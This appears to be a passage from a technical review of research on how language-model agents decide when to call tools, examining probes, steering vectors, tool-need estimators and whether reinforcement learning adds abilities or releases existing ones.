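| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 37.8% | 14.8% | 61% |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 30.5% | 19.9% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 28.7% | 15.9% | 45% |

The figures therefore support the claim on arithmetic. On TruthfulQA, the minimum share of errors they guarantee is below half, so the claim that most errors arise there depends on the traced questions. Those seem to include the roughly 570 questions used to train the probe. A probe with about 4,000 weights can fit 570 examples almost perfectly even if they share no pattern, which would make the model's knowledge look better than it is.

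Never calling the tool would have cut Qwen3-8B's mismatch on arithmetic from 41.6% to about 14%, so most of its fall to 9.4% needs no information about individual problems. Llama's fall on arithmetic does need such information, because never calling would have left a mismatch of about 41%. The experiment measures only mismatch, so it does not show whether the answers became more accurate.

Cheng and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether the model would call a tool, which was easier than predicting whether it needed one. They compared the directions of the two probes' weights using the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In the middle layers of the Qwen models, the two directions partly lined up on arithmetic. At the last layer and last token, where the model computes its next word, they were almost at right angles. The cosine for the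 70-billion-parameter Llama was −0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on TruthfulQA.

They explain the mismatch by the probes being nearly at right angles, but this is closer to restating it. Whether the models need a tool barely correlates with whether they call one, so probes trained to predict the two should have different weights. In a space with 8,192 dimensions, as in this Llama, even two random directions are nearly at right angles, with a typical cosine of about 0.01. Two probes at right angles can also give correlated scores, because the numbers in a hidden state tend to rise and fall together.

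Many of the mismatches were on questions where the probe's estimate was close to 0 or 1, so the gap does not come mainly from borderline cases either.

### Self-knowledge or difficulty?

The tracing shows that the hidden state contains enough information to make a better decision. That information might be "I will get this wrong" or just "this is a product of two three-digit numbers". In the second case, the probe supplies the fact that such products are too hard, which it learned from labels that the model never sees. On arithmetic, a rule outside the model that predicts need from the number of digits might well do better than the model's calls. Tracing the questions through this rule would then also place most of the errors between "knowing" and "doing", although the rule doesn't measure what the model knows.

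Cheng and colleagues' arithmetic set makes the second reading plausible because its 13 families of problems range from sums of two small numbers to chains of nearly 40 terms. They note that difficulty is much easier to see in the text of an arithmetic problem than in that of a factual question, which would explain why the probe does worse on TruthfulQA. Using each model's own failures as labels does not settle which reading is right. If all the models found the same problems hard, a probe could still learn the level of difficulty at which each model starts to fail.

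*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* offers some evidence against the simplest version of this objection. The probe's AUROC was at least 0.83 within each of the easy, medium and hard levels. But each level mixes different kinds of task, and some kinds are harder than others, so recognising the kind of task would still help the probe. The researchers therefore trained a second probe to tell easy tasks from hard ones, without using any record of what the model got right. They used each probe to control Qwen3-4B's tool calls, by a method described below. At about 0.46 calls per task, accuracy was 84.8% with the need probe and 82.2% with the difficulty probe. Training on labels from the model's own attempts thus seems to help, though the need probe also had 900 training examples and the difficulty probe only 600. The researchers say their result does not rule out surface cues.

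Evidence from a different kind of probe is weaker still. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a hidden state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once, with the aim of making the features recognisable to a person. They trained a linear probe on these features to predict whether an agent's next step should be a tool call. The probe was right on 75.3% of steps for GPT-OSS-20B and 71.4% for Google's Gemma 3 27B, where always giving the more common answer would score about 51%. Probes on the raw hidden states predicted better, but Tatsat and Shater argue that the features are easier to inspect.

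Their labels for whether a step needed a tool came from the next step recorded in the dataset, so they were the same for both models. The features that mattered most were numbers, measurements, and legal or formal language, which also describe the request more than the model. When GPT-OSS skipped a call that the dataset required, the probe flagged the step about 75% of the time. But it also flagged 74% of all the steps that required a tool, so it flagged these steps about equally often whether or not the model was about to skip the call.

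Tatsat and Shater then set the ten most important features to zero, which changed the probe's prediction on four of ten steps for GPT-OSS. They did this after extracting the features, so it could not affect the language model's behaviour. The test therefore shows only which features the probe relies on. They say that testing what the model relies on would require intervening while it generates text.

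Asking a model whether it needs a tool works worse than using a probe. When Cheng and colleagues first asked models for a yes or no, the answers had a correlation of 0.07 to 0.23 with actual need on arithmetic, and Llama 3.1 8B answered "no" to every TruthfulQA question. Asking also changed whether the models called a tool on up to 49% of problems. In the When2Tool tests, telling Llama 3.3 70B to reason about whether it needed a tool before acting cut its accuracy from 83.1% to 47.9%. The model wrote that it intended to call a tool but never produced a valid call.

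### Acting on the probe with one sentence

When2Tool used the need probe to choose the first sentence of each reply. If the probe's score was below a threshold, a program started the reply with "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise, the program started it with "I need to use a tool for this question." The model wrote the rest of the reply and could still do the opposite of what the first sentence said. The table gives the results for a threshold of 0.5.

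| | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, with the sentence | Change in calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 88.2% | 88.3% | −21% |
| Qwen3-4B | 89.2% | 88.5% | −38% |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.7% | 92.4% | −45% |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.1% | 90.1% | −52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.5% | 69.7% | −36% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.1% | 88.3% | −34% |

On average, *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* reports 38% fewer calls and a 1.7-point loss of accuracy. One Llama model lost nearly 10 points, while the other, Llama 3.3 70B, gained 5. The gain probably has little to do with the probe. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 made the program insert the "directly" sentence far more often, but Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy stayed between 88% and 89% and its number of calls hardly changed. The sentence's content mostly had no effect on the model, but having its reply started for it somehow improved its accuracy.

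A better test of the signal keeps the two sentences and changes only the method for choosing between them. On Qwen3-4B, the researchers replaced the probe with either the model's own yes-or-no answer about whether it could manage without a tool or the probability it assigned to opening a call. At about 0.76 calls per task, accuracy was 90.4% with the probe, 87.1% with the yes-or-no answer and 85.6% with the call probability. The model, the tools and the number of calls were the same, so most of this 3-to-5-point difference should come from choosing better when to call. Few studies of trained models isolate the value of that choice so clearly.

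Results on ordinary search questions are harder to interpret. With Qwen3-4B, the probe's AUROC was between 0.64 and 0.84 on six sets of questions, well below its level on the researchers' own tasks. On HotpotQA, the method cut searches from 802 to 404 over 250 questions while accuracy rose from 26.0% to 28.8%, a gain of seven questions. But simply telling the model that tool use was mandatory cut searches to 367 and left accuracy at 26.0%. Most of the reduction on HotpotQA therefore came from stopping repeated searches, which does not require knowing which questions need a search.

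### A direction that switches calls on and off

Probes find information in a model, but a model may never use information that a probe can find. To show that something in the hidden state affects a decision, researchers have to change it and watch the decision change. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, did this for the choice to call. They wrote pairs of coding requests that differ in a single verb, such as "write" and "discuss", and kept 500 pairs in which the verb decided whether Qwen3-8B called a tool. Then they worked as follows:

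1. They copied the hidden state of the prompt's last token from a "write" prompt into its "discuss" twin, one layer at a time. At layer 24, the copy made the model call a tool every time.
2. They averaged the difference between the two hidden states at that layer over 300 pairs. The result is a single list of numbers, which they call the tool-call vector.
3. On the 200 remaining pairs, they added the vector to the "discuss" prompts and subtracted it from the "write" prompts.

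| Where they applied the vector | Calls caused by adding it | Calls stopped by subtracting it |
|---|---|---|
| New coding pairs | 100% | 100% |
| Web search, database queries and email | 100% | 100% |
| Long telecom dialogues with 16–43 tools | 70% | 37% |
| Requests with no verb of command | – | 93% |

The perfect scores come from prompts that Gong and colleagues selected because one word could flip the decision. The telecom dialogues are a fairer test, and there the vector still changed far more decisions than a random vector of the same length, which changed at most 1.5%. Vectors made the same way worked in six other models, though less well in some.

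Cheng and colleagues obtained similar control by moving hidden states along the direction given by their action probe's weights. On mismatched arithmetic problems, this corrected at least 94% of the decisions in both models they tried. On TruthfulQA it corrected at least 97%, except for Qwen3-8B's missed calls, of which it corrected only 66%.

Gong and colleagues also traced the tendency to call a tool to the prompt's template for writing calls. With the full prompt (a role, a description of the tools and the template) and a neutral request, Qwen3-8B gave a call an average probability of 0.85. Without the template this fell almost to zero, and with the template alone it rose to nearly 1. Verbs such as "discuss" lowered the probability to 0.004 by activating features that oppose the call. When the researchers silenced five of these features, the model called a tool on a quarter of the "discuss"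 prompts. In this model, then, the prompt makes calling the default and the request may suppress it. That fits the needless arithmetic calls the same model made in Cheng and colleagues' tests, though nobody has shown that the cause is the same.

None of this shows that the model's decision to call a tool depends on whether it needs one. "Write" and "discuss" differ in what the user wants, not in whether the model can do the task without a tool, and Gong and colleagues did not test whether the calls were appropriate or even correct. Only the action direction has been shown to control calls, while the need direction has only been shown to be predictive. Cheng and colleagues say that steering along the need direction would be meaningless because nothing in the output reveals a model's internal belief, but the output does include the call itself. If pushing a hidden state towards "need" made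 calls more likely, that would be good evidence that the need signal influences the decision. If it changed nothing, the case that the signal is disconnected from the decision would be much stronger.

### Need, utility and affordability

A model that judged its need for a tool perfectly would still not make perfect decisions about when to call it. Wu and colleagues consider need and benefit, which they call necessity and utility, along with affordability, which is whether the gain from a call justifies the resources it uses. With a budget of K calls, the best policy uses them on the K questions with the largest positive gains, even if those aren't the questions the model does worst on.

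Tool calls often don't help even when a model needs help. By Wu and colleagues' standard, GPT-OSS-120B needed help describing 350 of 500 subjects. They sorted its scores into low, middle and high bands, and forcing it to search moved only 44% of those 350 descriptions into a higher band. Even if a controller had detected need perfectly, most of its searches would not have raised the description's band.

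To compare these standards with the models' own judgments, Wu and colleagues asked each model whether it needed help and then recorded whether it called a tool. GPT-OSS-120B judged its need well but called tools on the wrong subjects. The small Llama's stated need was only weakly related to its calls, and GPT-5.5 both overestimated and underestimated its need. When told what each call cost and how much money was left, models often exceeded the budget.

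Wu and colleagues then trained small neural networks on each open model's last hidden state, one to predict need and others to predict utility. For most models, the need estimator was more accurate than the model's own statements. The next table shows how much it helped when the models could search for at most 40% of the subjects. To score the model's own decisions, they allowed its calls in order until they reached the limit. The last column gives the expected score from searching for a random 40%, calculated from the published scores with and without search.

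| | Model's own calls | Need estimator | Random 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.72 (30% searched) | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-30B, instruction-tuned | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 (none searched) | 0.75 | 0.75 |

For five of the models, choosing when to search with the estimator scored 3 to 5 points higher than choosing at random. The estimator helped most with models that searched almost every time when left to decide for themselves. GPT-OSS-120B got the same score from its own decisions with fewer searches, so the hidden-state estimator gave it no benefit. For Mistral, the estimator was no better than random, which is consistent with its AUROC of 0.55 on this task. On factual questions from real users, the estimators' AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.67 across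 the six models, not far above guessing. Wu and colleagues used only the last layer, so a better estimator may be possible.

Predicting utility was generally harder than predicting need, and describing the tool to the model did not reliably help.

Confusing the two lowered Mistral's score on word problems with large numbers, where it could use a calculator. When Mistral decided for itself, it called the calculator on 5% of the problems and scored 0.51. When the need estimator decided, Mistral called it on 43% and scored 0.43. The extra calls went to problems the estimator judged too hard for the model alone, but Mistral used the calculator so badly that these calls reduced its score.

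### What would training have to add?

If the need signal is real self-knowledge, much of learning *when* to call a tool is connecting a signal the model already has to an action it can already take. That would count as elicitation, and it should take few resources. The probes learned a usable version of the signal from 90 examples, and CARL's critic, which is also a learned estimate of competence, is a small addition to the model it guides.

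If the hidden states mainly record how difficult a question looks, the model would still have to learn which questions are too difficult for it, and that limit moves as training improves the model. The same shift may have made the knowledge bonus that Lin and colleagues tested less effective. Whatever the hidden states record, the model also has to learn how much a call helps, and it seems able to learn this only from experience with the particular tool. Training with outcome reward can provide that experience wherever a call changes the chance of a correct answer.

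A model may not learn to act on what it knows about needing a tool, even when it is trained on that information. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* fine-tuned three models on the same labels it gave the probe. The examples were direct answers for tasks the model had solved alone, and complete tool calls for the rest. The models mostly learned to answer better: accuracy rose by 2 to 3 points, but only one model made fewer calls. With 6,000 examples instead of 900, Qwen3-4B called tools slightly more often than before training. The researchers say another training recipe might work, and Adapt-LLM did learn to skip retrieval from similar labels.

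All five of these studies examined finished models. Researchers could test what reinforcement learning contributes by training a need probe on the same model before and after outcome-reward training, using questions whose wording doesn't reveal their difficulty. If the probe predicts equally well both times but the model's calls follow its predictions more closely afterwards, training has taught the model to use a signal it already had. If the probe's predictions improve, the model has learned something new about its own limits.

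## Does the training add an ability or release one the model had?

Testing a need probe before and after training would show whether the model had gained information about its own limits. Most researchers who ask whether reinforcement learning adds abilities use a cruder test that doesn't require access to hidden states. They give the untrained model many more attempts at each problem. If it solves a problem once in fifty attempts and the trained model solves it nine times in ten, training has made an existing solution reliable. If the untrained model never solves a problem that the trained model can, training seems to have added an ability.

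### The dispute over pass@k

Yue and colleagues (2025) applied this test to mathematics in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared pass@k for models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models were well ahead with one attempt, but the scores converged as k grew. They concluded that training had shifted probability towards solutions the base model could already produce. Many attempts can hide a large difference in reliability, since a model with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts.

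In the main reply, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen and colleagues (2025) argue that many of the correct answers that the base model finds only after many attempts come from wrong reasoning. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have about a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. When Wen and colleagues counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct, the trained model kept its lead at large k on competition problems. However, another language model judged the reasoning, so the stricter measure has errors of its own.

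### Attempts and searches as two budgets

Search agents might differ from maths models because one attempt can include several searches, and a later search can depend on an earlier result. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, a model must first find out who directed the film. If it may search only once per attempt, more attempts won't help unless it already knows one of the two facts.

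Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, therefore gave the model two budgets, k attempts and at most T searches in each. Their measure, PASS@(k,T), is the chance that at least one of the k attempts succeeds. They made n = 64 attempts at every question under each search limit and counted the successes, c. Then

PASS@(k,T) = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

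where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If 2 of the 64 attempts succeed, a random 8 of them include a success 24% of the time. When k is 64, the measure is simply 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 if none did.

The researchers trained two copies of an instruction-tuned, 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the same 200 HotpotQA questions. One copy learned to imitate worked solutions, which they built from the dataset's labels showing where the evidence is. The other learned by GRPO with an exact-match reward. Each question came with ten paragraphs, two of them useful, and a keyword search over these returned the best match.

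The table shows how many of 100 test questions of each kind the models solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five searches per attempt. The brackets give questions gained and lost relative to the base model.

| | Base model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, no search tool | 84 | 89 | 84 (+3, −3) |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 (+5, −2) | 86 (+5, −1) |
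| Two dependent searches | 77 | 73 (+3, −7) | 81 (+5, −1) |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands what the agent can do on questions that need dependent searches. On those questions, the trained model was slightly worse than the base model with one attempt (33.5% against 36.3%), about level with four, and 4 percentage points ahead with 64. Yue and colleagues found the opposite pattern in mathematics, where the two models converged as the number of attempts grew.

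### Is the expansion real?

The evidence that training expanded the model's abilities is that the model gained five questions and lost one. If training had no effect, gains and losses would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. The comparison between the two trained models is stronger evidence. Reinforcement learning solved nine dependent questions that imitation never did, and imitation solved one that reinforcement learning never did. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. The claim that imitation shrank the base model's abilities rests on three gains and seven losses, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

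The maths questions were meant to be a control, since neither copy had trained on maths. Yet on six of them, either the base model or the copy trained by reinforcement learning succeeded where the other failed, and the imitation copy solved five more than the base model. That is a bigger net change than the four-question gain on dependent searches. Reinforcement learning also gained five questions and lost one on independent searches, so the results don't show that the expansion is specific to dependent ones. Pooling both kinds of search gives ten gains and two losses. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time. Reinforcement learning may well have widened what the agent could find in 64 attempts, but the pooling was chosen after the results were known, when it is easy to find a favourable combination.

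The result also depended on when the model was tested. At step 850 of training, it solved 78 dependent questions, one more than the base model, and at step 1,000 it solved 81. A variant with a bonus for unusual searches stopped early, at step 700, with four gains and three losses. Zhai and colleagues trained each model only once, so how much results vary between runs is unknown.

Even a reliable gain would not show that the base model was unable to solve the new questions. A model with a 1% chance of success fails all 64 attempts 53% of the time, and 64 failures are compatible with a chance as high as 4.6%. Suppose training raises the chance on one question from 1% to 5%. The trained model will probably succeed at least once in 64 attempts, while the base model has about a 50% chance of failing them all. If that happens, the question will be counted as a new ability, although training only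 made success five times more likely.

Zhai and colleagues formally define the boundary by unlimited attempts. But a model that samples its words has a tiny chance of producing almost any short answer, so nearly every question would fall inside that boundary. Lin and Xu avoided this problem in their theory by ignoring outputs below a probability threshold. In the experiment, the number of attempts acts as the threshold, so changing that number would move the boundary.

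The results without search show that "never solved" can be misleading. On questions that compare two things, the base model got only 6 of 100 right at least once in 64 attempts when it could not search. The copy trained by reinforcement learning got 24, and the imitation copy got 67. Most such questions offer two options, such as which of two magazines started first, so random guessing should get nearly all of them right at least once in 64 attempts. The base model must have seldom given a usable answer, perhaps because its instructions described a search tool and it kept producing search calls. By the formal test, imitation added 61 abilities here, but much of that gain was probably just the model giving usable answers more often.

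The pattern on dependent questions may also simply reflect more varied attempts. In 64 attempts per question, the copy trained by reinforcement learning produced an average of 45.5 different sequences of queries, compared with 40.1 for the base model. More variety can lower the success rate of each attempt and still raise the chance that at least one succeeds. Raising the base model's sampling temperature, which makes its choices more random, might therefore produce the same crossing curves. Zhai and colleagues used only one temperature and list a comparison of several as an urgent next step.

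### A change in when to stop

The same experiment contains a clearer effect, on single attempts at the questions that compare two things.

| Most searches allowed | Base model | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.7% | 28.9% |
| 2 | 31.6% | 29.9% |
| 3 | 20.1% | 28.1% |
| 5 | 18.6% | 27.8% |

Zhai and colleagues prove that raising the search limit can never lower the score, but the proof assumes that the model behaves the same way under every limit. The base model's score fell 13 points when the limit rose from two searches to five, so its behavior evidently changed. It probably lost points because it kept searching when it could have answered. The trained model lost only 2 points. It was slightly behind the base model with two searches and 9 points ahead with five, so its lead seems to come from deciding better when to stop.

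This improvement nearly disappeared when the models got 64 attempts: with five searches allowed, the base model solved 82 of these questions and the trained model 86. The base model could stop in time, but did so unreliably. On dependent questions, extra searches did not hurt the base model, so training had no such error to correct.

### Queries or reasoning?

Zhai and colleagues also tried to find what training had changed. They took 200 successful attempts by the trained model on dependent questions and measured the base model's perplexity on the text. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability a model gives each word, so a perplexity of 2 means a typical probability of one half. It was 2.07 for the search queries and 3.08 for the reasoning and final answers. From this they infer that training mostly changed how the model reasons about search results.

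But queries are naturally more predictable than prose because they often repeat names from the question, so the base model's own attempts might show a similar difference. Isolating the effect of training would require the same two figures for those attempts.

In a second test, the researchers took the queries and results from one model's successful attempt, removed the reasoning, and asked either model to answer from the results.

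| Searches by | Answer by | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 10 of 77 |
| Base model | Trained model | 11 of 77 |
| Trained model | Base model | 12 of 81 |
| Trained model | Trained model | 12 of 81 |

If anything, this result favours the trained model's searches over its reasoning, the opposite of the perplexity result, but the differences are only one or two questions. All the search results came from attempts that had succeeded, yet the models answered only about one question in seven correctly. The new prompt asked for a concise answer, and the test cut the model off at the first line break, so it may have measured how the models handled an unfamiliar format as much as anything else.

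In the transcripts of all five gained questions, the base model's first search found the paragraph with the linking name, but the model then reworded the first question, wrote too narrow a query, or picked the wrong name. The trained model copied the right name into its next query. The change is in how the model uses a search result. None of the tests measured whether the model chose the right questions to search on.

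Zhai and colleagues explain their results as reweighting, in which training makes the base model's more successful strategies more common and adds few new ones. That explanation fits their data fairly well, but it is close to a definition of elicitation. If the base model already had these strategies, it should also find them given enough attempts.

### Steering a base model's reasoning

Another way to test for an existing ability is to try to bring it out without training the model. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They paired each "thinking model", which writes long reasoning before it answers, with the base model it came from, and nudged the base model towards particular kinds of reasoning while it wrote.

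1. They averaged the thinking model's hidden states over each sentence of its reasoning and used a small sparse autoencoder to sort the sentences into 5 to 15 categories. Typical categories were calculation steps, breaking a problem into parts, and declaring an answer.
2. For each category, they learned a vector to add to the base model's hidden state. They trained it at places where the two models would write different next tokens, so that adding it made the thinking model's token more likely. A small network learned how strongly to add it.
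3. When the base model then worked on a new problem, the thinking model read along. If both would write the same next token, a program left the base model alone. If they disagreed, the thinking model's hidden state determined the category, and the program added that category's vector.

The score measures how much of the accuracy gap between the base and thinking models this steering closes. If the base model scores 60%, the thinking model 90% and the steered base model 84%, steering has recovered 80% of the gap. For four models trained by reinforcement learning, steering recovered 76% on average across three sets of maths problems, with vectors added at only about 5–12% of tokens. For four distilled models, which learned by imitating a stronger model's reasoning, the average works out at about 8.5%. Venhoff and colleagues' summary gives 11% for this group, but that figure seems to include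 QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training.

The comparison at 32 billion parameters is the fairest because all three thinking models came from the same base model and reached similar accuracy. The table gives accuracy for the base, steered and thinking models, in that order.

| Thinking model and its training | GSM8K | MATH500 | Gap recovered, three problem sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero (reinforcement learning) | 69.5 / 95.5 / 97.2% | 61.1 / 81.8 / 95.8% | 68% |
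| R1-Distill (imitation) | 69.4 / 78.4 / 97.6% | 61.0 / 66.4 / 97.5% | 20% |
| QwQ (both) | 69.7 / 77.9 / 97.9% | 60.9 / 66.3 / 98.3% | 20% |

One task was to find the largest value of |a| + |b| + |c| if ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for every x from 0 to 1. The base model got it wrong. The steered model first arrived at 1, rejected that as too low, tried a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1, and got the correct answer of 17. The base model could evidently do each of these steps, since its own weights produced them with steering at the right places.

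Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already has, whereas imitation changes the steps themselves. Their controls indicate that both the timing and the choice of step matter. On the 1.5- and 32-billion-parameter models trained by reinforcement learning, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap on GSM8K and MATH500. Adding vectors at random positions reduced recovery to −8% and 28%, and choosing a random category at the right positions reduced it to 20–28%.

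However, deciding "when" in this experiment can include detecting errors. The thinking model has to run at every token so that the program can compare the two models and find where the base model is about to depart from it. Suppose the base model is about to write a wrong digit in a calculation and the thinking model would write the right one. The program catches the error because the thinking model disagrees, and the added vector gives the base model a chance to write something else. The experiment therefore shows that the base model can carry out many of the steps, but not that what it lacks is small or easy to learn.

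The size of the gap also depends on the prompts. The thinking models were told to reason step by step, while the base models were deliberately given only the question. A better prompt might have recovered some of what steering did. Steering also recovered less in larger models on the harder problems. At 7 and 32 billion parameters, it closed between 49% and 60% of the gap on the two harder sets, so training could have added something else. The distilled models disagreed with their base models on more tokens, and a handful of vectors may be too few to reproduce a very different style of reasoning. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their method of finding vectors could also be at fault.

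### More self-correction and more doubt

If training teaches a model when to check its work or reconsider, the extra checking should fall where it helps. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, examined 15,282 pieces of reasoning from 15 models and had GPT-4o mark which of nine behaviours each contained. Thinking models corrected themselves, tested alternatives and expressed uncertainty much more often than ordinary instruction-tuned models. To see whether a behaviour went with success, the researchers calculated its lift:

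lift = accuracy when the behaviour is present − accuracy when it is absent

In text-only language models, expressing uncertainty had a lift of −14 points, testing alternatives +1 and self-correction +12. Well-calibrated confidence (certainty that matched the strength of the reasoning) had a lift of +80 points but was no more common in thinking models. So the behaviours that became more common were not those most closely tied to correct answers.

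The 80-point figure is probably inflated, because GPT-4o was given the correct answer when it labelled the reasoning, which would make it less likely to label confidence as well-founded when the answer was wrong. Lift also has the same flaw as comparing searched with unsearched questions, because models express uncertainty and correct themselves more on hard problems. Nyandwi and colleagues reduced the effect of difficulty by comparing eight attempts at the same question. In a thinking version of Qwen3-4B, attempts with self-correction were 27 points more accurate than attempts without it, close to the 31 points for calibrated confidence. Expressing uncertainty still made almost no difference.

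Some of the extra self-correction thus appears well placed, but the extra doubt does not. Reinforcement learning may not have caused either. In the OLMo-3 family, the thinking version already corrected itself in 34.5% of its answers after supervised fine-tuning alone, compared with 1.0% for the ordinary version. Counting how often a behaviour occurs before and after training is weak evidence about whether it occurs at the right times, for the same reason that counting tool calls is.

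### Facts that become easier to recall

Reinforcement learning can also change what a model answers without a tool, which affects when it should use one. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA questions without a search engine, using a reward based on its answers. Its accuracy on new TriviaQA questions rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. To reduce the effect of wording on these scores, they used another model to extract a single answer from each reply. Under exact matching, the gain is much larger, from 36.5% to 63.6%, but much of it comes from the model learning to answer in the expected form.

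The gains were smaller on other datasets: 4.2 points on Natural Questions, 2.1 on HotpotQA, and 0.6 on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. The SimpleQA change could be due to chance. Part of the gain on TriviaQA may be specific to its style of question. Fine-tuning the model on correct reasoning it had produced before training raised TriviaQA accuracy by only 3.7 points.

Even before this training, GPT-OSS-20B recalled more when it reasoned before answering. It scored 45.2% when it had to answer without reasoning, 60.1% with its usual reasoning and 61.2% when told to think step by step.

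*Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues, 2025) reports a stricter test of whether training releases stored facts. The researchers used a large text corpus to estimate how often a subject and its answer had appeared together in pre-training. They then selected questions that the model had failed three times, training on those whose answers never appeared with the subject and testing on those whose answers often did. The two sets covered different kinds of relation, so training could not supply the test answers.

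Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the test questions from 0% to 10.1% for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and to 7.05% for a 30-billion-parameter one. Fine-tuning on the correct answers to the same training questions gave both models less than 1% accuracy. Further experiments varied the training method on the smaller model.

| Training method | Accuracy on the test questions |
|---|---|
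| Imitating supplied answers | 0.96% |
| Imitating its own correct attempts, collected once | 2.40% |
| Imitating its own correct attempts, collected afresh throughout | 9.62% |
| GRPO on attempts collected once | 3.37% |
| GRPO on attempts collected once per pass through the data | 7.69% |
| GRPO on fresh attempts before every update | 10.1% |

Most of the gain comes from training on fresh attempts by the current model. Once the attempts are fresh, also making the worse attempts less likely, as GRPO does, makes little difference. A model that repeatedly imitates its own latest successes gets most of the benefit of reinforcement learning, so the line between reinforcement learning and imitation is less sharp than it seems in the steering study.

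The 0% starting point slightly exaggerates the improvement. A model that recalls a fact 10% of the time fails three times in a row 73% of the time, so the model could probably already answer some test questions occasionally. The low scores from the weaker training methods suggest that this explains only a small part of the gain. Some of the supposedly unseen training facts must also have been known or guessable, because questions the model never answers correctly give GRPO no training signal.

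Zhang and colleagues found related evidence in released models. On multiple-choice questions about medical codes, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 77.8% and the ordinary DeepSeek-V3 scored 54.1%. Prompting both models to work down through the hierarchy of codes reduced the difference from about 24 points to 7.5. DeepSeek-V3 evidently had much of the knowledge already, although the two models differ in many ways besides reinforcement learning.

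### Old decisions and new recall

If training improves a model's recall, searching can become the wrong decision for some questions where it was right at the start. Suppose a model answers a certain kind of question correctly 30% of the time from memory and 60% of the time with a search, so it should search. If training raises those rates to 70% from memory and 65% with a search, searching lowers its accuracy by 5 points.

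A model that has learned to search nearly every time may be slow to learn this. If it searches in 98% of its attempts, a group of eight attempts contains no answer from memory 85% of the time, so GRPO cannot compare searching with answering from memory. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by running tool-free attempts at every training step.

No one has yet shown how often this happens in a search agent, because neither recall study gave the model a tool. Training with a tool could plausibly improve recall, given how much tool-free accuracy rose in the crop-and-zoom experiments. But an agent that searches on every question gets little practice in recalling facts, so its recall may improve much less than that of a model that has to answer from memory.

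### Is good timing an ability?

The case for calling good timing elicitation starts from how little a tool call requires. The untrained model can already open a call and can already decline to. On any single question, a model that calls half the time has a success rate of

(p0 + p1) / 2

where p0 is its chance from memory and p1 its chance with a call. This is at least half of the larger chance, so perfect timing can at most double the success rate, and about twice as many attempts make up the difference. If the better option succeeds 10% of the time and the worse one never does, a model with perfect timing has a 57% chance of at least one success in 8 attempts. A model that tosses a coin has a 56% chance in 16. The tool may bring new solutions within reach, as Lin and Xu's token-budget argument shows for code, but choosing when to use it adds none.

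The opposite argument is that this calculation is the wrong test of timing, because good timing is a pattern across questions and pass@k scores each question separately. A model that tosses a coin to decide whether to search will soon search on any given question if it is run repeatedly, but its chance of making the right choice on all of 100 questions is about one in 10³⁰. Its user can't rerun each question and keep the right answer either, because someone who could recognise the right answer would have little need to ask. The model can't tell which questions need a search, and running it more times doesn't change that.

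The 10³⁰ figure is weaker evidence of a new ability than it seems, because any gain in reliability looks enormous when compounded over enough questions. A model that is right 90% of the time has a 0.003% chance of getting 100 questions right in a row, and one that is right 99% of the time has a 37% chance, but this gap doesn't show that only the second model has the ability. A better argument is that a model needs some internal signal that distinguishes the questions where a call helps. If the untrained model already has that signal, teaching it to act on the signal is elicitation. But learning which tool results will help, or which questions the model can now answer from its improved memory, requires information that the untrained model may not have.

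Ma and Hewitt raise a related doubt about separating timing from reasoning. Their trained model often reached the right answer earlier in its reasoning instead of reasoning more deeply. They place better calibration and better reasoning on a spectrum, because a model that answers early may have correctly detected that further reasoning was unnecessary. On that view, stopping at the right point is part of being good at the task. It would still count as a new ability only if the untrained model could not detect when to stop, and testing with more attempts at each question cannot show whether it could.
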